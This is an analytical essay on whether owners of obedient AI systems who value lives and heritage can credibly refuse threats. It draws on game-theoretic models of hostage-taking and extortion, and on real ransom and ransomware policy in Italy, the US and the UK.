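# Can AI owners who care about lives and heritage credibly refuse to give in to threats?

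## Why owners who care about fragile things need their refusals to be believed

A refusal commitment is a policy, fixed in advance, of conceding nothing to threats whatever is at stake. Governments announce such policies about ransom for hostages, and strategists have studied their logic since the early Cold War. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the person who made it worse off, so anyone who expects to get nothing in return has no reason to make it. A party that would certainly refuse, and that everybody knew would refuse, should therefore seldom be threatened. But the other side has to believe the refusal, and a promise to let hostages die rather than pay is hard to believe.

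The same problem could arise with advanced AI. Suppose that AI systems come to do most of the world's work, including its bargaining and fighting, and that each faithfully obeys its owner, whether a person, a firm or a state. (No developer can guarantee such obedience today.) Some owners want only to grow by gaining more energy, computing power and territory. Human-centred owners use their AI systems for the sake of particular lives, places or works that someone else could destroy, such as a population, an old city or a library. Even if its AI systems are obedient, a human-centred owner may be unable to hold its own against a rival that has only resources to lose.

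### Copying a rival's strategy

One well-known argument suggests that owners who care about fragile things can gain about as much influence as owners who care only about growth. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, considers humans competing with "unaligned" AI, meaning AI that does not share human goals. It assumes that whatever such an AI could do to gain flexible influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something analogous and gain about as much. Influence is flexible if its holder can later use it for any purpose. If the AI builds factories or saves, the humans can do the same. The two sides' different values show only at the end, when each uses the influence it has gained. The same reasoning applies when AIs are obedient, with the growth-only owner in place of the unaligned AI.

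Wei Dai objected in a comment under the post that the "assumption" looked more like a goal for researchers, and one worth having only if winning influence would get people most of what they want. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for other arguments, but agreed that the research goal should have its own name. Dai's condition matters for threats because an owner could end up with as much flexible influence as any rival and still have lost the people it wanted that influence for.

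Christiano also listed ways the assumption could fail, and three of them bear on threats. The plainest is human fragility. People die in conditions that machines survive, so a conflict that wrecks everyone's surroundings does more harm to the side with people in it. The second is value-sensitive bargaining, in which the terms depend on what each party cares about as well as what it owns, and the party that dreads a breakdown more tends to settle for less. The third is recklessness. An actor that minds catastrophe less can run risks that others will not, and can benefit from their caution.

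His reply to such worries was that a majority can stop a minority. If owners who detest such conduct hold most of the world's resources, they can forbid it and enforce the ban without having to outbargain the reckless few. That is a good answer to a threatener who has to grow large before he becomes dangerous. It is weaker against someone who already controls a dam or a pathogen, because he needs only enough power to do the damage, and the majority has to act while he still holds the hostages. The reply also doesn't address a threatener who belongs to the majority.

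Owners who care about people have a vulnerability that growth-only owners lack, because they have to protect fragile human bodies. A human-centred owner can copy a growth-only rival's factories and armies, but can't copy its indifference without giving up the values that the factories and armies were meant to serve. An opponent can threaten a growth-only owner's property too, but that owner will weigh a lost factory against the demand like any other business cost, and can build another.

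Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe where this might lead in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether groups with different values could reach a very good future through trade. In their example, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he does not value at all. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with good values may be less inclined to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

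Threats that are carried out could be even worse. On moral views that give suffering more weight than happiness, spending a small share of the world's resources on carrying out threats might cancel most of the value of the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is not obvious that all parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented extortion, or that such a system would last. They also say that they have not studied the subject in depth and that little public writing on it exists, partly because learning about threats can make threats more likely. The Forethought essay therefore shows one way well-meaning groups could lose, but does not estimate how likely that is.

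### Threats, warnings, offers and sanctions

An owner who means to refuse all threats has to know which announcements are threats. For this purpose, a threat is a conditional announcement of harm that the speaker (the threatener) would have no reason to inflict except to extract a concession.

*Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, by the legal scholar Einer Elhauge (2016), offers a workable test for telling threats from warnings, which is to ask what the speaker would have done if nobody could make the threat. Suppose a firm wants a valley for a reservoir and tells the owner of the monastery there. The firm has given a warning, even if it would take money to build elsewhere, and the owner is better off for hearing it, because the two can now look for a deal that both prefer to a flooded monastery. If the firm has no use for the valley and drew up the plans only to collect a payment,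 it has made a threat. Refusing to deal protects the monastery when the plans are a threat, but may lead to its being flooded when the firm really wants the reservoir.

Elhauge applied the test to a dispute over Medicaid, the American public health programme for people on low incomes. Congress had told the states that they would lose their existing federal Medicaid money unless they expanded the programme. Elhauge classes this as a contrived threat because Congress had no wish to end Medicaid. The Supreme Court struck it down, but allowed Congress to withhold the additional money from states that declined the expansion. Elhauge counts that as a warning, because Congress would never have paid the additional money for anything else.

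Elhauge's test also covers threats disguised as warnings, a trick that obedient machines would make easy. A threatener can commit himself first, say by building a device that will wipe an archive on Friday unless a payment arrives, and then describe the coming loss as a plain fact. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished threats from warnings by the speaker's interests just before speaking, which by Elhauge's reading would make the announcement a warning. Elhauge calls it a threat, because nobody would have built the device if threats were impossible.

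Offers and threats differ in what happens after a refusal. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on an AI safety forum, points out that trade negotiation is full of small threats to walk away. But a seller who walks away leaves the buyer roughly where he began, while an extorter who carries out his threat leaves the victim worse off than if they had never dealt with each other, and usually leaves himself worse off too.

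Lawful sanctions are harder to classify. A court that fines a polluter announces harm that it has no reason to inflict except to influence behavior, which sounds like a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, classes such penalties as retaliation, since they answer somebody's harmful or uncooperative act. Laws that punish people for failing to help a stranger in an emergency are harder to classify this way. A pure egoist would by default walk past the stranger, so the law threatens him with harm to make him help, which is technically extortion. The essay answers on practical grounds that the average person gains from living under such laws and loses from living among extortionists, and so has good reason to accept the laws and condemn the extortion. This seems right, but it gives little guidance to two states that each regard their own sanctions as law and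 the other's as blackmail. An owner who refused to yield to sanctions of every kind would be an outlaw, so the commitment has to specify its limits beforehand. Any vagueness in those limits gives the owner an excuse to concede later.

Refusing to concede is also different from refusing to talk. In June 2015 US President Barack Obama reaffirmed that his government would make no concessions, such as ransom, to terrorist groups holding American hostages. A directive his government issued at the same time still lets officials communicate with hostage-takers, directly or through intermediaries, to secure a hostage's safe recovery. Talking can buy time or reveal where the hostages are, but it may also do harm if the hostage-taker takes it as a sign that a payment is coming.

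### How credible a refusal has to be

The credibility of a refusal is the threatener's estimate of how likely the owner is to refuse when the time comes. An owner who would refuse but isn't believed will still be threatened, and will suffer the harm after refusing.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example with two people, Alice and Bob. Each has 10,000 dollars and cares only about money, with every dollar counting equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her 500 dollars to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob pays her 1,000 dollars. If Bob pays, Alice ends with 11,000 dollars and Bob with 9,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, she has 9,500 dollars and he has nothing.

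Once Alice has made the threat, paying costs Bob 1,000 dollars for certain, while refusing costs him, on average, 10,000 dollars multiplied by the chance that she presses. Paying is therefore cheaper whenever he puts that chance above one in ten, so Alice does not have to be very convincing. But paying once may bring further threats, from Alice or from others who hear of it. If it would lead to four more demands of the same size, all of which Bob would meet, giving in costs him 5,000 dollars altogether, and he should pay only if he thinks Alice is more likely than not to press. Reasons like this lead people to adopt a general policy of refusing instead of deciding each case on its merits.

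Alice's side yields the number that matters for deterrence. Write G for what the threatener gains from a concession, K for what it costs to carry out the threat, and p for the credibility of the refusal. With probability 1 − p Alice expects a concession worth G, and with probability p she expects a refusal, after which she pays K. Her expected gain from making the threat is

(1 − p)G − pK.

If she makes no threat she gains nothing, so the threat is a losing bet for her when pK is larger than (1 − p)G, which rearranges to

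p > G / (G + K).

With G at 1,000 and K at 500 the threshold is 1,000/1,500, or two-thirds. Bob does not need Alice to be sure that he will refuse, only to think it more than twice as likely as not. The picture changes quickly with the cost of the button:

| Cost of carrying out the threat (K) | Credibility needed to deter a demand for 1,000 dollars |
|---|---|
| 5,000 dollars | 0.17 |
| 2,500 dollars | 0.29 |
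| 500 dollars | 0.67 |
| 100 dollars | 0.91 |
| 10 dollars | 0.99 |

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, a related essay, uses the ratio of the threatener's possible gain to his possible loss, G/K, and suggests as a rule of thumb that extortion works well only when this ratio is above one. At a ratio of one, the owner needs a credibility of one half. The essay leaves open how credibility fits into its framework, and the credibility threshold is one way to include it.

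The bottom row of the table is the most worrying for human-centred owners, because fragile things are often cheap to destroy. A library can be burned down with a match. If carrying out the threat costs 10 dollars and a concession brings in 1,000, the threat is worth making even if the threatener sees only one chance in a hundred that the owner will give way. A leaked memo or a wavering minister could create that much doubt. Retaliation helps by raising the threatener's cost, which moves the owner up the table. In one variant of the example, Bob also has a button, which destroys 2,000 dollars of Alice's money and 1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, her cost rises from 500 to 2,500 dollars and the credibility he needs falls from 0.67 to 0.29. Christiano's majority could do much the same for its members by punishing anyone who carries out a threat, if it can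 find the culprit and the culprit expects it to act.

Bob's own stake is not in the formula, but it affects what Alice will believe. She will more easily believe that Bob would refuse if her demand is nearly as large as the harm she threatens. If she demanded 9,000 of his 10,000 dollars, paying would save him only 1,000 dollars. If an owner thinks no amount of money could make up for losing a city or a family, hardly any demand comes close to the harm. The threatener can then demand more, which raises the threshold, without making a refusal any easier to believe.

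The threshold rests on the assumption that the threatener always carries out a refused threat, but real threateners are less consistent. Daniel Ellsberg observed in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture first given in 1959, that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out would hurt the threatener or even be irrational. He described four ways around this: the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something that he will forfeit if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear irrational. If a threatener follows through only with probability q, he loses qK on average when the owner refuses, and the threshold rises to G/(G + qK). If Alice presses her button half the time, Bob needs a credibility of four-fifths instead of two-thirds. A pure bluffer risks nothing, so only certainty of refusal would remove his reason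 to try. The assumption therefore makes deterrence look somewhat easier than it is, although refusing a bluff does the owner no harm.

Reputation can raise or lower K. A gang may earn respect by carrying out its threats, which lowers the real cost, whereas a firm that did so might lose its trading partners. *Factors of extortion scenarios* leans towards the view that these effects usually hurt the threatener, but says this is far from clear.

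The remaining question is how an owner could bring a threatener to put a probability of two-thirds, let alone 0.99, on a refusal that would mean losing something irreplaceable. Pessimists think this is impossible because the plan that was best beforehand stops being best once somebody holds the hostages, a problem known as time inconsistency. Others trust law and standing policy to take the decision away from whoever would be tempted to give in. Some decision theorists argue that one can become the kind of agent that ignores threats, and that threateners will recognise such an agent and leave it alone. A newer idea is to delegate the decision to an AI agent whose instructions are fixed beforehand. Other researchers would refuse only in part, or would deflect threats towards something the owner does not mind losing. Much of the disagreement is over three factual questions: whether public pressure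 or a change of leader undoes a refusal, what owners do when a threat arrives despite the commitment, and how AI agents behave when threatened.

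## The view that the promise breaks once hostages are taken

Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will never build dams there. If people believed the announcement, they would build their houses elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses are standing, the government will prefer dams to flooded homes, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, used this example to explain time inconsistency. Pessimists about refusal commitments think the same problem arises with hostages, because once they are taken, an owner who cares about them will prefer giving in to losing them, and the hostage-taker can foresee this.

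The government in the story isn't short-sighted. It weighs every future effect of its decision, and by then the dams really are the better choice. What it leaves out is that the expectation of dams brought the houses there in the first place. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period version, S measures how well society does, x₁ and x₂ are what other people decide in each period, and π₁ and π₂ are the government's policies. A policy is consistent if each period's choice is the best one given everything already decided, so a government that chooses π₂ consistently takes x₁ as fixed. The best overall plan also allows for the influence of π₂ on x₁, which adds this term to the condition for choosing π₂:

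(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The first factor is how much people change their behavior now because of the policy they expect later. The bracket is how much that change matters to society. The consistent policy is the best one only if one of the two is zero. In a hostage case, π₂ is the owner's answer to the hostage-taker, and x₁ is the hostage-taker's earlier decision to take hostages. The owner made the commitment to influence that decision, so an owner who decides afresh after the hostages are taken has no reason to count the first factor.

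### What a kidnapper can earn from a family

In 1976 the economist Reinhard Selten had worked out how a kidnapping would go if nobody had pledged anything. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate his game. A kidnapper decides whether to seize someone and, if he does, demands a ransom D. The family answers with an offer C, anywhere from nothing to D. The kidnapper has nothing to gain by killing the hostage, and a rational one never would, but Selten allowed for a kidnapper who loses his head. The chance of that is

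α = a(1 − C/D),

where a is a number between 0 and 1. If the family pays in full the hostage is safe, and if it offers nothing he dies with probability a. The police catch the kidnapper with probability q in either case. If they catch him after a release, the family gets its money back and he suffers a loss X. If the hostage dies, the family suffers a loss W.

Selten solved the game from the end backwards. The family compares the ransom with the risk, and will pay in full any demand up to

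D* = [a/(1 + a)] × [W/(1 − q)].

If the kidnapper demands more than D*, the payer offers less than he asks. He therefore demands exactly D*, which gives him an expected gain of aW/(1 + a) − qX, and he goes ahead with the kidnapping whenever that gain is above zero.

Suppose that a is 1/2, W is $300,000, q is 1/5 and X is $100,000. The kidnapper demands $125,000, the family pays, and his expected gain is $80,000. He would decide against the kidnapping only if the hostage's life were worth less than $60,000 to the family. If better policing raises q to 1/2, the demand rises to $200,000, because the family now has an even chance of recovering the money. The kidnapper's expected gain falls to $50,000, but the family's expected loss stays at $100,000.

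W appears in both formulas, so a family that cares twice as much faces a demand twice as large, and kidnappers will take risks to target it that would otherwise deter them. A family that could bind itself to offer nothing would avoid both problems, because the kidnapper would face the dangers of the crime and gain nothing. But once he has the hostage and has demanded 125,000 dollars, offering nothing costs the family 150,000 dollars on average, while paying costs it 100,000. The family will therefore want to pay, and the kidnapper knows this before he starts.

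### Adding a pledge and protection

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit in advance never to negotiate, and how much it should spend on making hostage-taking difficult. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, later set out the order of moves. The government first decides how much to spend on protection, and the more it spends, the more likely a raid is to fail. The attackers then decide whether to attack, based on their estimated chances of capturing hostages and winning a concession. If they capture hostages, the government concedes or refuses. The game can therefore end with no attack, a failed raid, a concession, or a refusal while the attackers hold hostages.

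Let f be the chance that the raid fails and L what the attackers lose if it does. As before, p is the credibility of the refusal, G is what a concession is worth to the attackers and K is what a refusal costs them. They attack if

(1 − f)[(1 − p)G − pK] − fL > 0.

Governments that forbid concessions assume that p is 1. Attackers can then only lose, so they stay away however poor the protection is. If p is 0, the pledge has no effect, and protection keeps attackers away only if f is greater than G/(G + L). If G is 30 and L is 20, the guards would have to stop more than three in five raids.

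Whether p can be 1 depends on the government's last move. Once attackers hold hostages, a government that refuses loses H, the harm to the hostages. A government that concedes loses the concession itself plus whatever it loses by breaking its word. It will refuse if H is the smaller loss. If H were smaller for every possible hostage, the government would still prefer to refuse after a capture, and its pledge would simply predict what it would do anyway. But the government makes its pledge before it knows who the hostages will be. If attackers capture somebody valuable enough, H is the larger loss and the government regrets the pledge. Attackers who expect this will put p near 0 for that hostage, whatever the government has announced.

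Sandler and his co-authors concluded that a no-concession policy works only under conditions that governments rarely meet. Sandler and Arce list four: the pledge must be credible, both sides must be certain about what is at stake, the attackers must gain only from concessions, and protection must be good enough to stop raids from succeeding, although a government that could stop every raid would hardly need the pledge. In *Terrorism*, a later handbook chapter, Sandler and Arce (2007) count at least five unstated assumptions. In *Calculating Terror*, a master's thesis on hostage-taking, Laster (2013) explains that the pledge would be fully credible only if conceding always left the government worse off than refusing, which depends on which hostages the attackers seize and how many.

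Even the policy's firmest advocates have broken it. The Reagan administration traded arms for the release of three American hostages in 1985 and 1986. Israel, which had the same policy, was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom attackers seized at Maalot in May 1974. A school full of children is about as valuable a target as an attacker could find. These are well-known failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often governments break such pledges. But in both cases, governments with strong reasons to keep their word reconsidered once they knew who the hostages were.

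### The threatener chooses what to take

In Lapan and Sandler's model, the government is unsure which hostages it will lose. A threatener who can pick his target is in a better position. Suppose, for example, that a human-centred owner would lose 30 by conceding, another 50 in reputation by breaking its pledge, and H by refusing. It would then lose 80 in all by conceding, so it refuses only if H is below 80. Suppose also that it cares about five things.

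| What the threatener can destroy | Harm to the owner (H) | Owner's cheaper course if he demands 30 | Largest demand worth meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records office | 20 | Refuse | None |
| Bridge | 35 | Refuse | None |
| Monastery | 60 | Refuse | 10 |
| Old quarter of a city | 100 | Concede | 50 |
| Town | 400 | Concede | 350 |

If threateners chose their targets at random, the owner would refuse three times in five. But a threatener who knows the figures will choose the old quarter or the town, where the pledge is weakest, and the owner will give in. He can believe that the owner would keep the pledge for bridges and still see that the owner won't keep it for these targets. He can also adjust the demand. The owner would lose the monastery rather than pay 30 but would pay 5 to save it, and a threatener who holds the town could demand more than 30.

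Suppose another owner has the same five things but cares twice as much about each. The harms become 40, 70, 120, 200 and 800, and the monastery also becomes worth seizing. The buildings and their guards are the same, so the second owner has more to fear only because it cares more, as in Selten's game.

Even if the owner would lose more by breaking the pledge, a threatener who can take more hostages may still win a concession. If the reputational loss rises from 50 to 90, the owner refuses whenever H is below 120, so seizing the old quarter is no longer enough. Seizing the next district as well can push H back above 120. Larcom, Sarr and Willems (2014), in *What shall we do with the bad dictator?*, found this effect in a model of war crimes. Other countries want dictators to expect prosecution, but once the killing has started they may prefer to offer an amnesty to end it. The International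 Criminal Court, founded in 2002, increased what those countries lose by abandoning the threat of prosecution, but the loss is still finite. Beyond some level of atrocity an amnesty is again the lesser evil, so a dictator who wants one may commit more crimes to reach that level. The model predicts fewer murderous dictators, because the court deters some, but worse behavior from those who remain. Larcom, Sarr and Willems draw the general lesson that it is dangerous to attempt a commitment one cannot make perfectly.

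Larcom and colleagues' evidence is suggestive at best. Joseph Kony's rebel army was fairly inactive before the court indicted him in 2005, and afterwards it rebuilt its numbers and launched a major offensive. In Congo, Bosco Ntaganda's group attacked the city of Goma soon after news emerged that the government would enforce his indictment, and a spokesman said the group only wanted the government to negotiate. But both men might have fought on because they had no safe way out, which Larcom and colleagues treat as a separate effect. Their example from Zimbabwe fits the model better. According to members of Robert Mugabe's own government, his lieutenants were abducting and torturing members of the opposition to force it to grant them an amnesty.

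Protection has a similar drawback, because it can shift attacks to other targets. Sandler and Arce report that when airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, terrorists switched at once from hijacking aircraft to kidnapping. They also note that as embassies compete to fortify themselves, the least fortified becomes the target. If an owner who cares about many scattered things guards the town, attackers may target the old quarter instead.

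### Where the argument could fail

All of this assumes that the threatener knows what the owner values. Selten's kidnapper knows W exactly, but a real one has to guess. In an early model that Sandler built with two other economists, terrorists estimate what a government will concede from what it conceded in the past. An owner might therefore try to hide what it cares about. A threatener who wrongly thinks the monastery is worth 100 to the owner will demand 30 and be refused. Enough such mistakes would make threats unprofitable, though the owner would lose some monasteries in the meantime. But people who love a place tend to say so, and spending heavily on guards also reveals what the owner values. The switch from hijacking to kidnapping shows that attackers compare targets by how easy they are to take, but it is weaker evidence that they can rank them by how much the victim would suffer.

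The attackers may not want a concession. If a group gains publicity or martyrdom from a refusal or a failed raid, K and L become negative in the formula for the attackers' decision, and the group will attack even when p is 1. Kydd and Walter, who study the strategies of terrorist groups, describe "spoilers", who attack to wreck a peace settlement, and groups that use violence to show the public that they are more determined than their rivals. Refusing to make concessions takes little away from either kind of group.

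Such attackers weaken the case for making the pledge, because it doesn't deter them, but they also make it easier to keep. Laster distinguishes kidnappers, who take hostages only if they expect a deal, from killers, who take hostages regardless and kill them even if the government gives in. A government that knew it faced a killer would refuse without any pledge, since conceding would save nobody. If the owner in the example thinks it equally likely that it faces a killer or a kidnapper, its expected loss from conceding is 80 plus half of H, and it will refuse whenever H is below 160. The pledge is therefore hardest to keep against kidnappers, the attackers it was meant to deter. Extortion between owners who want resources from each other looks more like kidnapping, and somebody who wants a massacre for its own sake isn't strictly a threatener.

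This view depends most on the assumption that the owner decides again once hostages are taken. That assumption fits governments well. Rodrik and Zeckhauser (1988) argue in *The Dilemma of Government Responsiveness* that people expect governments to respond to emergencies and push them to do so, which makes governments less able than individuals or firms to commit to not responding. One of their examples is a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack and may lose more than it gains by retaliating. An owner who answers to nobody might be better able to keep the promise, but a hostage's family also answers to nobody and can still find it hard to refuse.

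If the owner could not intervene, the size of H would no longer matter. Sandler and Arce suggest that this would take something like a constitutional amendment or a costly punishment for conceding. The punishment only raises the level of harm at which the owner would concede, unless it is larger than any harm a threatener could arrange. It is also not obvious that an owner should want to bind itself completely before it knows what will be at stake. In a later model by Lapan and Sandler, a government unsure how strong a terrorist group is does better by surrendering to groups whose first attacks exceed a certain level than by never surrendering. The government sometimes regrets surrendering, because a weak group can spend most of its resources at the start to look strong.

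### Repeated threats and the value of a reputation

The example puts the cost of a broken pledge at 50, and an optimist can fairly object that this is too low for an owner who expects many threats. Suppose that one concession brings a fresh demand for 30 every year afterwards, and that the owner gives each year 90 percent of the weight of the year before. The later demands then cost it

30 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 270,

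and it should refuse whenever H is below 300, provided that refusing does keep later threateners away. At 95 percent the limit rises to 600. A reputational cost of 50 would mean that the owner gave each year less than two-thirds of the weight of the one before, which is very impatient. Lapan and Sandler took this point seriously. According to Laster, their results suggest that building a reputation for never conceding might be the best policy over many periods, though they did not analyse that case in detail.

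The value of a reputation depends on who is deciding. An official who will leave office in four years and counts only the demands that arrive before then puts the later loss at about 93 instead of 270. Rodrik and Zeckhauser make the same point about a government that lets a dictator fall to set an example, since most of the benefit goes to its successors. Secrecy also lowers the expected loss. If the owner thinks there is one chance in three that anyone will learn of a payment, it will count a reputation worth 270 as 90. The Reagan administration's arms deals were secret until the press exposed them.

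A known end to the series of threats causes a different problem. Econlib, an economics website, explains Selten's reasoning with a firm that threatens a price war in every market a rival enters. The rival sees that fighting all those wars would cost the firm more than they are worth, and enters. An owner who accepts losses now to discourage later threats is in the firm's position. If everyone knows which threat will be the last, the owner has no reputation to protect when it arrives and will concede. Refusing the second-to-last threat then can't prevent the last one, so the owner concedes to that too, and so on back to the first. Kydland and Prescott note that such reasoning needs a final period to start from. An owner who can never be sure that a threat is the last one avoids the problem, and most owners are probably in that position most of the time.

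Reputation helps least against a very large threat that can be made only once. An owner can refuse a large threat if conceding would invite enough others. If threateners would come back every year with demands for 300, the later losses at 90 percent would be 2,700, so the owner could refuse even if it meant losing something worth nearly 3,000. But suppose someone gets one chance to destroy the town in the table, demands 30, and can never threaten it again. Later threateners can reach only the other four things, which are worth 215 altogether. By conceding, the owner would lose at most 245, even if it later lost everything else it cares about, while by refusing it would lose 400. An owner who cares about one population more than everything else combined faces the same problem whenever someone gets a single chance to destroy that population.

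## The view that law and standing policy can hold a refusal, and whether refusal deters

The argument that a refusal breaks once somebody holds hostages depends on the person who loves the hostage also controlling the money. A law can give that control to someone else. A mother would give a kidnapper everything she owns, but her bank manager and the magistrate who freezes her account don't love her son. If she can't move the money without their consent, the kidnapper has to persuade people his threat doesn't frighten.

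A legislature also counts costs that a family ignores. In the example built on Selten's model, paying costs the family $100,000 on average and refusing costs it $150,000. But suppose that every two ransoms encourage one further kidnapping, of a different family, which then pays as well. Counting the later victims, each ransom costs families

100,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = $200,000.

If refusing to pay ransom encourages no kidnappers, a legislature that cares equally about every family would forbid payment, even though each family would want to pay if its own child were taken. The legislature can also decide before anyone knows whose child will be kidnapped.

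A law can forbid people to pay a ransom or take away their means to pay it. If the law only punishes payment, a parent who fears for a child may risk a fine or even prison, so the size of the threatened harm still matters, as it did for an owner with only a reputation to lose. Taking away the means to pay works however much the payer cares, because a family without money can't pay a ransom. Neither kind of law has to stop every payment to deter kidnappers. If a kidnapper who is refused loses half as much as he would have gained from being paid, as Alice did, a law that stops more than two payments in three is enough to deter him.

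### Freezing a family's money

*Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021) counted 688 kidnappings for ransom in Italy between 1968 and 2012. Law No. 82 of 15 March 1991 tried to prevent ransom payments by allowing the authorities to freeze the assets of a victim and the victim's immediate family. But a family can avoid the freeze by keeping the kidnapping secret until it has paid. It can also borrow from friends, or use cash and money held abroad. The law also let a judge authorise a ransom as part of a controlled police operation.

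Selten's model gives an idea of how tight a freeze has to be. Let M be the most that the family can still raise. If M is below the sum he would otherwise demand, a kidnapper who knows M will ask for exactly that, and his expected gain is

(1 − q)M − qX,

where q is again the chance that the police catch him and X is what he then loses. With q at 1/5 and X at $100,000, kidnapping still pays whenever the family can raise more than $25,000. If the police catch half of all kidnappers, the figure rises to $100,000. A leaky freeze may therefore be enough where the police are good, and almost useless where they are bad.

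A kidnapper who doesn't know about the freeze, or doesn't believe in it, is more dangerous. Suppose he demands the original $125,000 from a family that can raise only $50,000. Even if the family offers all $50,000, the hostage has a three in ten chance of dying in Selten's model. *Ransom Kidnapping*, an encyclopedia article by Vannini, Detotto and McCannon, describes the same trade-off. Limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping rarer, but may have unintended effects on how many hostages die and how long kidnappers hold them. Kidnappings have tended to be shorter, though, where policies discouraged families from paying.

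Most of the fall in Italian kidnappings came before the 1991 law, although kidnapping disappeared in the years after it and supporters gave the law some of the credit. Barbieri and Mete counted 511 kidnappings from 1974 to 1984, or 46 a year, and 102 in the next ten years. Even if all 102 had happened before the law came into force, the average for those years would have been only 17. By then the Calabrian gangs were moving into the cocaine trade, which paid better and carried less risk. Barbieri and Mete see both the freeze and the drug trade as contributing factors, but put more weight on police conduct and on the parties, which had begun to compete for votes over who could protect victims. They add that this competition gave the last kidnappers more leverage over a weak government.

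Deaths are no easier to interpret, because policies other than the freeze could have affected them. Kidnap victims died in 79 of the 654 cases whose outcomes Barbieri and Mete analysed. In *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015) studied Italian kidnappings from 1960 to 2012 and found that deaths became more common after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping. A kidnapper who already faces a very long sentence has less to lose by killing a hostage who could testify. The trend reversed when Italy later raised the penalty for murdering a hostage. Any comparison of deaths before and after 1991 therefore has to separate the effect of the freeze from the effects of these sentencing changes.

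### Bans on paying terrorist groups

Other governments have banned payments to certain recipients instead of restricting access to the money. The United Nations keeps a list of groups linked to al-Qaeda, and member states must prevent financial transactions with them. Yet according to International Affairs Review's *How Much are Americans Worth?* (2015), neither of the two Security Council resolutions on kidnapping for ransom requires states to stop ransom payments. American law makes it a crime to give material support to a foreign group the government has designated as terrorist. As the Atlas Institute (2020) explains, the designation depends on the group's ability and intent to engage in terrorism and on its threat to US national security, so the ban doesn't cover ransoms paid to ordinary criminals.

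A payer can cross that boundary without knowing it. Pirates seized the American ship's captain Wren Thomas off Nigeria in 2013 and released him for a ransom. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a policy paper by Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman, reports that the FBI later told Thomas the money might have gone to the terrorist group Boko Haram. Criminal gangs also sell hostages to terrorists, and some pretend to be terrorists to frighten payers more.

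Governments that want to pay ransoms can do it through somebody else. The reporter Rukmini Callimachi told the American broadcaster PRI (2014) that every country denied paying, but that only the British, American, Canadian and a few small European governments actually didn't pay. The others used intermediaries so that they could deny it. Callimachi estimated that al-Qaeda and its direct affiliates had earned more than $125 million this way in five years. The leader of its branch in Yemen wrote to a colleague in 2012 that "kidnapping hostages is an easy spoil".

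Prosecutors are also reluctant to enforce a ban against a victim's family. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins 2018), a paper for the research organisation RAND, reports that American officials warned at least two families of hostages in Syria that they could face prosecution. One was reportedly the family of James Foley, the first American the Islamic State (ISIS) beheaded there. Justice Department officials later said they had never considered prosecuting such families, and in 2015 President Obama confirmed that the government wouldn't do so. A kidnapper who followed the news would have had little reason to think the law could stop a family from paying.

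Companies are easier to bind than families. An insurer has a licence to lose and no child in danger, and few people would object if a court fined it. *Four Myths About Ransoms* describes a British ban on insurers reimbursing ransoms paid to terrorists. The ban relies on the separation between love and money that makes the legal view attractive. Clendenin had earlier argued in a law journal that the US no-concessions policy was "toothless" while American companies and their insurers went on paying.

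### Bans on paying ransomware gangs

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data, usually to extract a payment. It suits this kind of law better than kidnapping does, because the victim is often a public body whose spending the state already controls. In 2021, North Carolina prohibited state agencies and local governments from paying attackers or communicating with them. Florida banned payments by state agencies, counties and municipalities in 2022.

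Britain already forbids government departments to pay ransoms, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes. On 3 December 2026 the government announced that it would extend the ban to the rest of the public sector and to operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. The extension is not yet law. Ministers will put it into the National Security Bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). Medium and large organisations will also have to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours of discovering them.

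Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports that the government dropped a proposal to make victims outside the sectors banned from paying ransoms notify officials before they paid. Notification would have let the government block payments that broke sanctions. Under the new plan, they disclose payments only afterwards, so the law will improve records of ransoms but won't bind these victims to refuse.

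Organisations will find the ban easier to obey if they can recover without the attackers' help. A hospital with good backups loses a few days' work by refusing, whereas one without them may lose its patients' records. Money for defences therefore makes refusing easier as well as preventing attacks. The government has promised £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses with their defences, though those businesses will remain free to pay. A hospital that can't recover its files might be tempted to hire a data-recovery firm for a fixed fee and not ask how the firm got them back.

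### The Tate's payment for information

The theft of two paintings by J. M. W. Turner shows how respectable people can make such an arrangement. Thieves took them from an exhibition in Frankfurt in July 1994. The Tate, the London gallery that had lent them, received £24 million from its insurers and bought back the title to the paintings for £8 million in 1998. It recovered one in 2000 and the other in 2002 by paying more than £3 million through a German lawyer who was in contact with the people holding them. An English court had approved the payment. The Tate called it a fee for information leading to the paintings' recovery and denied that it was a ransom.

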